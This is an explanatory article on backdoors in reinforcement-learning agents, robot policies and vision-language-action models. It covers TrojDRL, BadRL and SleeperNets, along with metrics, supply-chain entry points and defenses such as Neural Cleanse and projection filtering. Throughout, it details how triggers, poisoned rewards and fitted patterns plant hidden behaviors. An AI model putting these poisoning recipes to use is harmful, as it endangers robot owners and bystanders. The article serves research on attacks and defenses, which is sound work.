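# Trojans in reinforcement-learning agents, robot policies and vision-language-action models

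## What a trojan in a policy is

A trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden behavior that someone plants in a machine-learning model before it goes into use. The behavior appears only when the model's input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. Otherwise the model works as its owner expects, so ordinary testing tends to miss the problem. Researchers first showed this with image classifiers, beginning with the 2017 paper *BadNets*. For example, an attacker could take a small share of the training photographs for a road-sign classifier, paste a yellow square onto the stop signs in them, and change their labels to "speed limit". The trained classifier would still recognize ordinary stop signs but would label a stop sign with a yellow square as "speed limit".

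A policy is a function, here a neural network, that maps what an agent observes to what it does. Policies play video games, steer cars and move robot arms. The yellow-square trick also works on them, but a policy's actions affect what it observes next, whereas a classifier's mistake on one photograph has no effect on the next. If a robot arm opens its gripper halfway to the shelf, the cup falls, and every later camera image shows a cup on the floor. One triggered action can therefore ruin the rest of a task, even after the trigger has gone. But its effect can also fade. Robot tasks often run for hundreds of steps, and *BadVLA* (2025), a study of trojans in robot models, lists this length as an obstacle for the attacker, since a small disturbance can disappear along the way.

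The outputs differ too, since a classifier chooses from a list of labels while a robot arm's action is often a set of continuous numbers. A wrong movement can therefore be anything from a slight drift to a different task altogether, so researchers judge the harm over a whole episode, the run of steps from the start of a task to its end. An untargeted attack succeeds if the agent fails in any way. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses what the triggered agent does, which can be much harder. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that to make a robot fetch the wrong object, the trojan has to stay in effect through the approach, the grasp, the transport and the placement.

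### Reinforcement-learning terms

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. At each step the agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a numerical reward, and the environment moves to a new state. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … The policy, written π, gives each possible action a probability in each state, and the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

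Suppose a robot has to put a cup on a shelf, with discount factor γ = 0.9. In the first state, the cup is on a table, and the robot can grasp it (reward 0) or knock it over (reward −1, and the episode ends). Once it holds the cup, it can shelve it (reward +1, and the episode ends) or drop it (reward −1, and the episode ends). Grasping and then shelving the cup gives a return of 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The current policy grasps the cup with probability 0.8 and, once holding it, shelves it with probability 0.9.

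The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s under the current policy. With the cup in hand, V = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. The action-value function Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. At the table, Q for grasping is 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and Q for knocking the cup over is −1. The value of the table state is the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities: V = 0.8 × 0.72 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.376. The difference Q − V is the action's advantage, which is 0.344 for grasping. Many training methods make actions with a high advantage more likely.

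Now suppose a red sticker sometimes appears on the shelf, and whenever it does, an attacker changes the rewards to +1 for dropping the cup and −1 for shelving it. The learning algorithm works as designed, so the robot learns to drop cups in front of red stickers. Changing rewards to teach a target action is called reward poisoning.

In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) planted trojans in agents that play Atari games and defined the attacker's aims as conditions on expected return. Without the trigger, the trojaned policy should earn almost as much as a normally trained one. With the trigger, its return should fall as far as possible below what the normal policy earns without the trigger. The normal policy's return should stay about the same whether or not the trigger is there. This last condition rules out triggers that would disrupt any policy, such as a bright lamp that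 confuses any robot.

### Three ways to train a policy

In online reinforcement learning, the agent learns from experience it gathers by acting in a real or simulated environment. An attacker can interfere with what the environment returns during training.

Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on a fixed dataset of recorded states, actions and rewards, and the agent does not act until training is over. Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *BAFFLE*, explain its appeal for tasks such as rescue work, where trial and error is slow or risky. The agent must learn from the records alone which actions lead to a high return, and it cannot repeat an action to check whether the recorded reward was genuine.

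Imitation learning needs no rewards. People demonstrate a task, usually by steering the robot by hand, and the policy learns to copy them. In the simplest version, behavioral cloning, the network learns to predict the action the demonstrator took at each recorded observation, much as a classifier learns to predict labels. Since there is no reward to poison, an attacker alters the demonstrated actions instead.

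### Vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, traces the term to RT-2, a 2023 Google model. Developers start with a vision-language model already trained on web images and text, then train it further on robot demonstrations until it produces actions. For a typical arm, an action is seven numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper.

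Developers get those numbers out of a model built for text in several ways. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks on these models, describes how the open model OpenVLA divides robot actions into 256 bins and represents each bin as an action token. OpenVLA then produces a movement one token at a time, as a language model produces a sentence. This is slow, at about six actions a second on a high-end consumer graphics card. Flow matching avoids the bins. During training, the software mixes a demonstrated movement A with random noise ε to get (1 − τ)ε + τA, where τ runs from 0 to 1, and the network learns to predict A − ε, the direction from the noise to the movement. In use, the network starts from pure noise and follows its predictions to a finished movement. *ScaleVLA* (2026), a model with 552 billion parameters, does this in four steps. OpenVLA-OFT, a faster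 variant of OpenVLA, predicts the numbers directly.

Recent models for robot arms mostly predict an action chunk, which is a short run of future movements. One pass through a large network then covers many control steps, and small errors have less chance to build up. During each chunk, the robot carries out movements that the model chose from an earlier image. Kadam and Parsa note that most VLAs receive only the current observation and keep no record of the past. In these models, a trigger that has left the camera's view can affect the next chunk only through changes it has already caused in the scene, such as the cup on the floor.

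The models in this table are among the open ones that researchers use most, with figures from Kadam and Parsa.

| Model | Parameters | Action output | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 7 billion | Bin tokens | 970,000 robot episodes pooled from many laboratories |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7 billion | Direct regression | OpenVLA, fine-tuned on smaller sets |
| π0 | 3.3 billion | Flow matching | About 10,000 hours of robot data, plus pooled episodes |
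| SmolVLA | 0.45 billion | Flow matching | 22,900 community episodes |
| X-VLA | 0.9 billion | Flow matching | 290,000 robot episodes |
| GR00T N1.7 | 3 billion | Flow matching | Robot data and 20,000 hours of first-person human video |

Few users train such a model from scratch. They usually download the weights and fine-tune them on demonstrations from their own robot. The downloaded model may itself be built on someone else's model. For example, *A1* (2026), an open VLA, starts from the weights of Molmo, an open vision-language model. A working robot policy can thus contain weights, data and code from several parties, and its owner may have checked none of them.

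### The LIBERO benchmark

Most trojan experiments on VLAs run in LIBERO (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a set of simulated robot-arm tasks built to study how robots carry knowledge from one task to the next. Each of its 130 tasks has a written instruction and 50 human demonstrations, and the simulator automatically checks whether the goal holds at the end (the bowl is on the plate, the drawer is open). The Spatial, Object and Goal suites have ten tasks each and vary the layout, the object and the goal respectively. A fourth suite has 100 mixed tasks, ten of them long, and VLA papers usually report those ten separately as LIBERO-Long or LIBERO-10.

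Current models score 97% or 98% on LIBERO, but these scores overstate their ability. Zhou et al. (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, attribute them largely to memorized training layouts. When they moved objects slightly, OpenVLA and π0 fell from above 90% to zero. In LIBERO-Plus, which also alters the scenes, a new camera angle or starting pose cut success from about 95% to under 30%. A trigger is often an extra object, which also changes the scene, so a clean model might fail in some of the triggered trials too. Running the clean model with the trigger in view controls for this. BadVLA includes that control, and the clean model still completed at least 93% of the LIBERO tasks.

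### Where a trojan can enter

An attacker needs access to only one stage of a policy's production:

- The training data. Anyone who publishes a dataset, or contributes to one, can alter some of the records. The attacker in Gong and colleagues' work never touches the environment or the training run. SmolVLA's demonstrations came from 481 community datasets.
- The reward. In reinforcement learning a changed number is enough, and Kiourti and colleagues kept their changes within the normal range of rewards so that nothing looked odd.
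- The simulator. A client may train in an environment that somebody else wrote. Its author controls the states and rewards but not the agent's choices, and the client can watch the training, so the attack has to be discreet.
- The training service. Large models are expensive to train, and many users pay a provider to do it. A dishonest provider can change the data, the training objective or the optimization procedure.
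- The training code. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) covers trojans that come in through components of the software supply chain for reinforcement learning.
- The finished weights. *TrojanTO* (2025) describes a company that downloads a trained policy from a public platform, and an employee who quietly fine-tunes the company's own weights on a small crafted dataset.

When several agents train together, an attacker can also act through another agent. In *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025), the attacker supplies a ready-made partner policy that influences the victim only through legal moves and has no more access than an honest partner would.

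### Trojans and adversarial inputs

A policy can also go wrong on a strange input when nobody has tampered with it. To make an adversarial input, an attacker alters an input after training, often slightly, to exploit a weakness the model already has, without changing the weights. A trojan does change the weights, and the attacker chooses its trigger in advance. The trigger can be an ordinary mug, which would not make a clean model misbehave.

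Li and colleagues tested adversarial attacks and trojans on three open VLAs. One adversarial attack, which searches for words to add to the instruction, succeeded on average in 79% of trials against OpenVLA, 7% against SpatialVLA and 0% against π0-fast. BadVLA's trojan scored 98% or more on all three. The comparison is rough because the trojan's author trains each model and the benchmark uses more than one measure of success. An adversarial method that freezes the robot also did better than the word search, scoring 60% or more on all three models. Li and colleagues still consider trojans better for making a robot carry out a long task chosen by the attacker, because training can teach the model new movements.

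### Measuring an attack

Most experiments can be described with three numbers: the attack success rate, the clean performance, and the performance of an untrojaned model. For example, a trojan might be meant to make a robot put a bowl in a bin instead of on a plate. The testers run 50 trials with the trigger and 50 without. If the bowl ends up in the bin in 40 of the trials with the trigger, the attack success rate is 80%. If the robot puts the bowl on the plate in 47 of the trials without the trigger, the clean performance is 94%. If an untrojaned model succeeds in 48 of 50 trials, the trojan has lowered clean performance by two percentage points. Fifty trials is a small sample, so the 95% confidence interval around the 80% runs from about 67% to 89%.

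The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that the attacker altered. With N clean records and M altered ones, it is M/(N + M), so 20 altered demonstrations in a set of 1,000 give a rate of 2%. Studies use different units, so their rates aren't always directly comparable. In *SilentDrift* (2026), an attack on VLAs, 2% is one altered episode per task. Kiourti and colleagues report 0.025%, but they counted individual game states, and that rate amounts to 20,000 altered states.

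Researchers also disagree about what counts as success, so the same robot behavior can get different scores. Suppose that in the ten triggered trials where the bowl missed the bin, the robot put it on the plate four times and failed altogether six times. Counting only the attacker's goal gives 80%. Li and colleagues' measure for untargeted attacks is one minus the task success rate, which gives 46 of 50, or 92%. BadVLA's formula compares the trojaned model with a clean one, with and without the trigger, and multiplies the two results. If the clean model succeeds in 46 of 50 trials with the trigger in view, the formula gives (1 − 4/46) × 47/48, or 89%.

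Another weakness of the untargeted measure is that it counts failures unrelated to the trigger. OpenVLA completes only about 54% of the LIBERO-Long tasks without any attack, so an attack that did nothing would score about 46%. For game-playing agents, Kiourti and colleagues instead measured the share of triggered states in which the agent takes the target action and the number of consecutive triggered states before it loses a life.

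Even with an agreed definition, the experimental setup can change the result a lot. Li and colleagues report that their targeted attack, BackdoorVLA, reached about 75% on OpenVLA with 4% of the data poisoned. Huang and colleagues got 10.6% from a version of it with 1% poisoned. They were using it as a baseline for their own method, and authors seldom tune a baseline as hard as their own method.

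## TrojDRL: trojans in agents that play Atari games

Until 2019, nearly all published work on trojans dealt with classifiers. That year, two groups planted trojans in agents within about a month of each other. The better known of the two attacks is TrojDRL, which Kiourti and colleagues posted online in March 2019 and presented at the Design Automation Conference in 2020. Papers that propose new attacks on reinforcement-learning agents often use it as the baseline. The online and conference versions differ in some of their numbers and in how much they claim.

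### An earlier trojan in a grid world

*Design of intentional backdoors in sequential models* (Yang, Iyer and colleagues, February 2019) describes an agent with a backdoor that changes its destination. The agent crosses a grid dotted with holes and sees only the 3 by 3 block of squares around it. Its owner wants it to reach the top right corner, and the attacker wants it to reach the top left. In some training episodes, a trigger appeared in the agent's view for a single step, and from then on the agent earned its reward only at the attacker's corner.

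The policy was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which carries an internal memory from one step to the next, so the trojan could outlast its trigger. On a 15 by 15 grid with 15 holes, the trojaned agent reached the attacker's corner in 97.6% of 1,000 trials after seeing the trigger once. Without the trigger, it reached the owner's corner in 95.9% of trials, compared with 98.6% for a clean agent. Yang and colleagues also found a few memory values that shifted when the trigger appeared and stayed shifted. When they changed these values by hand, the agent switched destinations but still avoided the holes. They suggested that a defender could monitor the memory for such shifts, though they expected that clean agents might sometimes show them too, for instance during a long detour.

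Their trojan also activated by accident, without the trigger. On an empty 23 by 23 grid, a layout the agent had not seen in training, it walked to the attacker's corner every time.

Both groups claimed to be first. The 2019 version of TrojDRL claims the first training-time trojans in deep reinforcement learning, but Yang and colleagues' agent contradicts this because it was also trained by reinforcement learning. In the published version, Kiourti and colleagues cite that work, point to its accidental activations and claim only the first trojan for A3C, a leading training algorithm at the time, and the first for such an algorithm with no loss of performance in clean play. These narrower claims are compatible with Yang and colleagues' claim, because their agent used a different algorithm and lost some performance in clean play.

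### The strong and the weak attacker

The attacker in TrojDRL tampers only with the states the agent sees, the actions it takes and the rewards it gets back from the game. The attacker cannot change the network's architecture or the learning algorithm.

A strong attacker, such as a dishonest training provider, can alter the states, actions and rewards. A weak attacker, such as the author of a tampered simulator, can alter only the states and rewards. The weak attacker cannot make the agent try the target action, so it has to wait until the agent happens to choose it.

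### Why the attack needs both rewards

A3C trains a policy network alongside a critic network, which learns to predict the value V of each state. After each action, the algorithm estimates the action's advantage as the difference between what the agent earned and what the critic predicted.

The trigger is a grey patch of 3 by 3 pixels in the top left corner of the game image, where nothing relevant to play happens. In a targeted attack, the attacker adds the patch to a small share of the training states and sets the reward in those states to +1 for the target action and −1 for any other. The strong attacker also sets the action, using the target action in half of the poisoned states and a different action in the other half.

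A simplified calculation that ignores later rewards shows what the −1 reward is for. If half of the poisoned states give a reward of +1 and half give −1, the critic learns to predict 0 when it sees the patch. The target action then has an advantage of 1 − 0 = 1 and every other action has an advantage of −1 − 0 = −1, so training pushes the policy toward the target action. Now suppose the attacker always forces the target action and gives +1. The critic learns to predict 1 for any state with the patch, whatever the agent does there, and the target action's advantage shrinks to 1 − 1 = 0. When Kiourti and colleagues left out the −1 in Breakout, the attack failed.

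The weak attacker uses the same rewards without changing the actions. An agent in training tries many different actions, so both the +1 and the −1 cases still occur.

The untargeted attack uses the effect that spoils the +1-only version. The attacker replaces the agent's action with a random one in each poisoned state and gives a reward of +1 every time. No action stands out as better than another, so the trained policy picks almost at random whenever the patch is present. This took between 80,000 and 320,000 poisoned states, depending on the game, while the targeted attack needed only 20,000 of the 80 million training states.

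Kiourti and colleagues spread the 20,000 poisoned states evenly over training, about one in every 4,000. When they put them all at the beginning, in the middle or at the end, the agent did not learn the trojan. When they poisoned a million states, about 1.25% of the total, the agent never learned to play Breakout properly, which an owner would have noticed. The +1 and −1 rewards stay the same whatever is happening in the game, and *SleeperNets* (2024) later proved that fixed rewards of this kind can fail.

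### What happened in the games

Kiourti and colleagues first tested six games: Breakout, Pong, Qbert, Space Invaders, Seaquest and Crazy Climber. The agents with a targeted trojan took the target action 99% to 100% of the time when the patch was on the screen.

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play. The testers picked a random moment, kept the patch on the screen from then on and counted the states until the agent lost a life. The average was 24 states for the strong targeted attack, 26 for the weak targeted attack and 20 for the untargeted attack. A normally trained agent lasted 723 states with the same patch in view. About 20 states pass between hits, so the trojaned agents typically missed the next ball or the one after. Without the patch, they lasted between 621 and 741 states on average, against 613 for the normal agent. The averages without the patch don't differ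 meaningfully, because the spread within each group was several hundred states.

The published version drops Pong and also reports points. Each cell below gives the average number of states with the patch until the agent loses a life, then the points it gains in that time.

| Game | Targeted, strong attacker | Targeted, weak attacker | Untargeted | Normal agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 24 / 1 | 27 / 1 | 32 / 2 | 822 / 250 |
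| Qbert | 34 / 70 | 35 / 658 | 68 / 965 | 570 / 7,890 |
| Seaquest | 33 / 10 | 40 / 7 | 124 / 32 | 274 / 220 |
| Space Invaders | 75 / 2 | 140 / 13 | 102 / 50 | 221 / 161 |
| Crazy Climber | 423 / 0 | 483 / 0 | 446 / 0 | 664 / 13,870 |

The weak attacker does nearly as well as the strong one in most games. This is perhaps the most worrying result here, because the client facing the weak attacker runs the training and can watch all of it. In Crazy Climber, the triggered agent survives almost as long as a normal one but scores no points, so survival time alone would understate the attack. The Space Invaders figures are noisy. The normal agent's 221 states have a standard deviation of 257, so the weak attacker's 140 could easily differ from it by chance.

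These trojans lack the kind of memory that Yang and colleagues exploited, and the testers kept the patch on the screen until the agent failed. In *BACKDOORL*, Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021) later objected that such attacks require the ability to change an agent's observations at will, which limits them to simple systems such as Atari games.

### Three detectors built for classifiers

Researchers had already built detectors for trojaned classifiers, and Kiourti and colleagues examined three of them.

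Neural Cleanse does not need the training data. For each possible output, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the model give that output on any input. If one output needs a far smaller patch than the others, that patch is probably the trigger. On the targeted Breakout agent, Neural Cleanse produced a pattern close enough to the real patch that a defender could reasonably claim to have found the trigger. On the untargeted agent, it produced four different patterns, one for each action, none of them the real patch. The search relies on the trigger leading to a single output, but the untargeted trigger can lead to any of them. In Crazy Climber, the triggered agent's mix of actions was also hard to tell from normal play without knowing what normal play should look like.

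To use activation clustering, a defender collects the training inputs for which the network gave the same output, records the activity of its last layer on each, and sorts these records into two groups. The poisoned inputs should form their own group because the network reaches the output for a different reason on them than on clean inputs. A client of a dishonest training company cannot use the method because they have no access to the training data. The method also failed when the data was available. Twenty thousand poisoned states among 80 million were too few to form a group. The agent also seemed to have two different reasons for choosing the target action in clean play, so the clean states split in two and the poisoned ones were grouped with one of the halves. This happened even when poisoned states made up 10% of the sample. Sorting into three groups did separate them, but Kiourti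 and colleagues could tell only because they knew which states they had poisoned.

Spectral signatures also uses the last layer's activity. The defender removes the training examples whose activity is statistically unusual and retrains the model on the rest. Kiourti and colleagues mostly argued that the method does not fit. It too requires the training data, and the retraining step has no obvious equivalent for an agent. Retraining the agent in its environment could expose it to more poisoned states, and training it like a classifier would require the correct action for every state, which nobody has.

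TrojDRL also said that all known defenses assumed a list of separate outputs, so they would not carry over to controllers that output continuous numbers. It did not demonstrate a trojan in such a controller, but said one was probably possible. Gong and colleagues later tried the same detectors on agents trained offline.

### Filtering the trigger out of the observation

In response, *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proposes a defense that does not try to find the trigger. It assumes a user who has downloaded a policy and lacks the resources to retrain it, but can run it for a while in an environment the attacker cannot reach. The user learns from these clean runs what normal observations look like, then removes whatever doesn't fit that pattern from each later observation before passing it to the policy.

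Suppose a screen has only three pixels, and the third is always 0 during clean play. A trigger sets it to 1, so the agent sees (0.4, 0.7, 1) instead of (0.4, 0.7, 0). If the defender keeps only the directions in which clean observations vary, the third pixel goes back to 0 and the trigger is gone. Real screens have thousands of pixels that vary together, so Bharti and colleagues compute the eigenvectors of the clean states' covariance matrix. Each eigenvector is a direction in the space of possible screens, and its eigenvalue λ measures how much clean play varies along it. The d eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues span the "safe subspace". The defender projects every observation onto this subspace and feeds the result to the unchanged policy.

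They prove a bound on how much return the user can still lose. Let V* be the return of the best policy in a clean environment and V′ the return of the filtered policy while the attacker is using the trigger. With enough clean samples, and with high probability,

V* − V′ ≤ L/(1 − γ)² · √(λ_{d+1} + … + λ_D) + ε

D is the number of values in an observation, γ is the discount factor and L limits how fast the policy's output can change with its input. The sum under the root covers the directions that the defender discards, so the first term accounts for the genuine detail lost with them. It is zero if clean play never varies in those directions. The second term, ε, is the error from estimating the subspace with a limited number of samples, and it shrinks as that number grows.

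The proof rests on three assumptions:

- Clean observations stay within a fixed range along the discarded directions.
- The policy's output changes at a limited rate, which is what L measures.
- The trigger lies entirely within the discarded directions, and the triggered observations are not too large on average.

The proof relies mostly on the third assumption, that the trigger lies wholly outside the safe subspace. Projection then deletes the trigger exactly, and the rest of the proof only has to account for the damage the filter itself does.

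The bound is numerically loose. Rewards in the proof run from 0 to 1, so with γ = 0.99 no policy's return can exceed 100, yet the first term is multiplied by 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000. The bound is therefore informative only when the discarded variation is close to zero. The number of clean samples it requires grows with 1/(1 − γ)⁴, which is 100 million at the same γ, before counting any other factors.

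The defense needed far fewer clean samples in the experiments. Bharti and colleagues planted trojans in two games with TrojDRL-style reward poisoning. In a version of Boxing where the agent reads 32 numbers from the game's memory, the trigger changed a number that is always zero in normal play. It made the agent walk up to its opponent and take punches without fighting back. In Breakout, the trigger was a 6 by 6 patch in the top left corner that made the paddle stand still. Even with the trigger active, the filtered policy in both games matched the trojaned policy's score in clean play. Boxing took at most a couple of dozen clean samples. The Breakout tests used up to tens of thousands, each from a separate episode to keep the samples independent, although about twice as many consecutive samples also worked.

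The number of directions kept, d, must be large enough to preserve the information the policy needs about the game but small enough to exclude the trigger. Bharti and colleagues set d at the point where the eigenvalues drop sharply, which kept 24 of 32 directions in Boxing and about 20,000 of 28,224 in Breakout.

Both triggers sat in a part of the observation that never changes in clean play, as the third assumption requires. The results therefore show that the method works when this assumption holds, but they don't test it against an attacker who knows about the defense. Bharti and colleagues named this assumption and the need for a clean environment as the limits of their defense.

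### Later tests of the attack and the defenses

Such an attacker would probably choose what *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) calls in-distribution triggers, which are situations that fit the normal range of the environment but almost never arise by themselves. A rare arrangement of bricks in Breakout would be one. It changes the screen in the same ways as ordinary play, so projection should leave it largely intact. The defense is also slow on images. Each step takes on the order of D² operations for an input of D values, or about 800 million for Breakout's 28,224. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors* (2024), a Bentham's Gaze post that presents a rival defense, criticizes the projection defense's computing time.

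The idea is still used in settings where the assumption is easier to accept. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) applies it to controllers for mobile-phone networks and reports full recovery of performance with as few as eight clean states. It again assumes that the attacker can only use triggers outside the safe subspace.

Other researchers tried to remove the trojan from the policy. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *BIRD*, judged the first defenses hard to generalize and scale, and proposed a way to detect and remove trojans from a trained policy without knowledge of the attack. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *SHINE*, reported much better results than existing defenses. A year later, *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* described InfrectroRL, an attack on the trained model that got past two leading defenses, including SHINE. The paper also described an attack through a component of the training software,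 which matched or beat TrojDRL while requiring less access.

TrojDRL's results also look less general than they did in 2019. *SleeperNets* reran the weak attack on Breakout and Qbert, found both games "highly susceptible" to poisoning of any kind, and moved its main tests to a racing game, a simulated robot car, highway merging and Bitcoin trading. *PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) still found that each existing defense needed access to the agent's internal parameters, worked only on whole models or whole episodes, or covered only certain types of attack.

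## BadRL and SleeperNets: which moments to poison and how to set the reward

TrojDRL spread its poisoned states evenly over training and gave each one a reward of +1 or −1. Two later attacks each change one of these choices. *BadRL* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2023) poisons only the moments when a wrong action does the most damage. In *SleeperNets* (NeurIPS 2024), the attacker computes a separate reward for each poisoned state from what happened later in the episode.

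### Finding the states where a wrong action costs most

In Breakout, a paddle that stands still while the ball is far away can usually catch up afterwards. If it stands still just as the ball comes down beside it, the player loses a life. A trigger in the first situation achieves almost nothing, but TrojDRL's evenly spaced poisoning treats both situations alike. Cui and colleagues rank states by what they call the attack value, which is the return the agent loses by taking the target action once and playing as well as possible afterwards:

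V_A(s) = Q*(s, best action) − Q*(s, target action)

Q* is the action-value function of the best possible policy. In the example of the robot that has to put a cup on a shelf, γ is 0.9 and the target action is "open the gripper". While the robot's hand is empty, opening the gripper wastes one step, so the expected return falls from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the attack value is 0.09. When the robot is holding the cup, putting it on the shelf returns 1 and opening the gripper returns −1, so the attack value is 2. An attacker with a small budget should poison the state where the robot is holding the cup.

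Nobody knows Q* exactly for a real game, so the attacker estimates it beforehand by training in a simulator of the task. During the victim's training, the attacker considers only states in which a good player would take one particular action, such as "move right" when the target action is "stay still". It poisons one of these states only if the state's attack value is among the highest seen so far, and it stops when the budget runs out. The attacker later uses the same ranking to decide when to show the trigger to the deployed agent.

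The rest resembles TrojDRL, except that the fixed reward is the smallest positive reward in the game, to keep it inconspicuous.

### Fitting the trigger to the task

An agent that sees only a few poisoned states tends to forget them, because millions of ordinary training steps keep changing the same network weights. Each training example pushes the weights in a direction called its gradient. Cui and colleagues therefore fit the trigger to the states they plan to poison, adjusting its pixels to maximize the mutual information between the gradients of the clean states and those of the same states with the trigger added. Mutual information measures how much one set of gradients reveals about the other. If the two sets are closely related, ordinary training on the game also reinforces the trojan.

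BadRL's abstract describes a distinct trigger for each targeted state, but the method section describes a single pattern fitted to the whole set of targeted states, and the Breakout agent's trigger has one fixed position on the screen. The trigger is probably better described as "fitted to the targeted states".

These methods assume the attacker has a lot of access. Cui and colleagues call their attack black-box because the attacker doesn't know the victim's learning algorithm, but the attacker has unlimited use of a simulator of the victim's task. Their example is an attacker who targets a self-driving car and collects data by driving in the same area. *SleeperNets* argues that an attacker is unlikely to have this access when the victim trains in a proprietary environment, and adds that fitting the trigger requires gradients from the victim's policy network. The second requirement is hard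 to reconcile with a black-box attack.

### What BadRL's experiments found

Cui and colleagues poisoned 0.003% of training steps in Pong and Breakout and 0.002% in Qbert and Space Invaders. They describe 0.003% as a tenth of TrojDRL's 0.025%, though it is closer to an eighth. In a training run as long as TrojDRL's, 0.003% would be 2,400 states instead of 20,000.

They then ran both attacks at the lower rates, with five training runs per game and 30 episodes per run. Each cell below gives BadRL's result, then TrojDRL's. "Performance lost" is the drop in score under attack, compared with a normally trained agent.

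| Game | Target action taken | Performance lost | Clean performance | Test states with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 100% / 99% | 100% / 88% | 100% / 99% | 4.7% / 12.5% |
| Breakout | 100% / 27% | 85% / 3% | 100% / 95% | 0.5% / 1.0% |
| Qbert | 100% / 35% | 76% / 5% | 94% / 78% | 1.0% / 2.0% |
| Space Invaders | 100% / 16% | 76% / 33% | 99% / 95% | 4.9% / 8.6% |

The last column helps in judging the threat after deployment. A Breakout agent lost 85% of its performance although the trigger appeared in only one state in 200. The comparison disadvantages TrojDRL, however, because it was tested at only an eighth to a twelfth of the poisoning rate at which it had achieved near-perfect success.

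BadRL's Breakout tests suggest that its effectiveness comes mainly from the fitted trigger, although an appendix to the paper largely credits the choice of moments. When Cui and colleagues kept the choice of moments but replaced the fitted trigger with a hand-made one, the attack success rate at a poisoning rate of 0.003% fell from 100% to 4%, below TrojDRL's 27%. The hand-made trigger needed ten times as many poisoned states to reach 93%, and clean performance dropped to 84%. At 0.3% it succeeded every time, but the agent could no longer play at all without the trigger. A weak attacker using the fitted trigger reached 88% at the lowest rate. Choosing the moments well may still explain why so few triggers do so much harm during play.

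Cui and colleagues also tested two defenses from the previous section. Neural Cleanse flagged two spots on the Breakout screen, neither at the trigger's position. Bharti and colleagues' projection filter, given 32,768 clean samples, left the attack success rate at 100%. Cui and colleagues think their fitted trigger changes the screen too little for the filter to remove it.

### Altering the record after the episode

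BadRL and TrojDRL alter training data one step at a time. The attacker sees the current state, immediately decides whether to add the trigger, then sees the agent's action and sets the reward, all without knowing how the episode will end.

In *SleeperNets*, the agent plays a complete episode in the unaltered environment, and the training software stores the states, actions and rewards. Before the learning algorithm uses this record, the attacker selects some of its steps, adds the trigger to the stored observations and changes the stored rewards. The agent then learns as if the trigger had been present during the episode. The paper calls this an outer-loop attack, and calls an attack made step by step during the episode an inner-loop attack. Both assume that the attacker has broken into the machine on which the agent trains, but the outer-loop attacker also knows everything that followed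 each step.

### Two environments that defeat a fixed reward

The point of knowing what followed is that a fixed reward can fail. Suppose the robot now has a whole tray of cups to put away, with the red sticker as the trigger and the rewards from the earlier example: +1 for dropping the cup, which ends the episode, and −1 for shelving it. But shelving the cup lets the robot continue with the tray, and suppose this next state is worth 5. With γ = 0.9, the two actions return:

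- drop the cup: 1
- shelve the cup: −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5

The robot learns to shelve cups whether or not the sticker is there, because it earns enough reward later to make up for the −1.

The paper's first counterexample has the same structure. The target action gives a reward of c once and ends the episode, while the rival action gives a reward of −c and leads to a state that gives c at every later step. The proof gives γ > 1/2 as the condition for the rival action to have the higher return, but it fails to discount the first of the later rewards, and the correct threshold is 2/3. The conclusion still holds, since practitioners usually set γ much closer to 1. For any constant the attacker picks, there is an environment of this kind in which the attack fails.

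An attacker who knows the task could set a larger reward. In the tray example, any reward above 2.25, with a matching penalty, makes dropping the cup the better action. But a larger reward can also change clean behavior, as the second counterexample shows. A fast and a slow route lead to the same finish, and the slow route passes through one more state. Without an attacker, the fast route is better because discounting shrinks a reward that arrives later. If the attacker poisons a share β of all states, and the agent collects c in each poisoned state by taking the target action, the extra state is worth about βc on average. If the reward at the finish is R, the slow route becomes better once βc exceeds (1 − γ)R. With R = 1, γ = 0.99 and β = 0.5%, any c above 2 is enough. The agent then takes the slow route even when no trigger is present, and its owner may notice.

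### A reward that cancels the future

The alternative is to change the reward by a different amount each time. In a state with the trigger, the attacker sets the reward to

r′ = 1[a = a⁺] − γV(s′)

Here a is the action the agent took, a⁺ is the target action and s′ is the next state. The first term is 1 if the agent took the target action and 0 otherwise. The second term subtracts the discounted value of s′. The learning algorithm always adds that value back, so the two cancel and only the first term remains.

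In the tray example, the reward for shelving the cup becomes 0 − 0.9 × 5 = −4.5. The discounted future rewards then add 4.5, so the return is 0. Dropping the cup earns a reward of 1 and nothing afterwards, so its return is 1. Dropping is now the better action, and would remain so even if the rest of the tray were worth 500.

This also affects the previous step. A state with the sticker is now worth 1 to a robot that drops the cup, while the same state without the sticker is worth 4.5, since shelving isn't penalized there. A robot that sometimes sees the sticker could learn to avoid picking up cups. To prevent this, the attacker also adds γ times the difference to the previous step's reward, or 0.9 × (4.5 − 1) = 3.15. The previous step then returns 3.15 + 0.9 × 1 = 4.05, the same as without the sticker (0.9 × 4.5).

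The attacker does not know V, so it waits until the episode ends and estimates each state's value from the rewards the agent collected from that state onward.

*SleeperNets* proves two theorems about an agent that trains under these rewards:

- A policy is optimal in the triggered states if and only if it always takes the target action there.
- A policy is optimal in the clean states if and only if it is also optimal there in the original, untouched environment.

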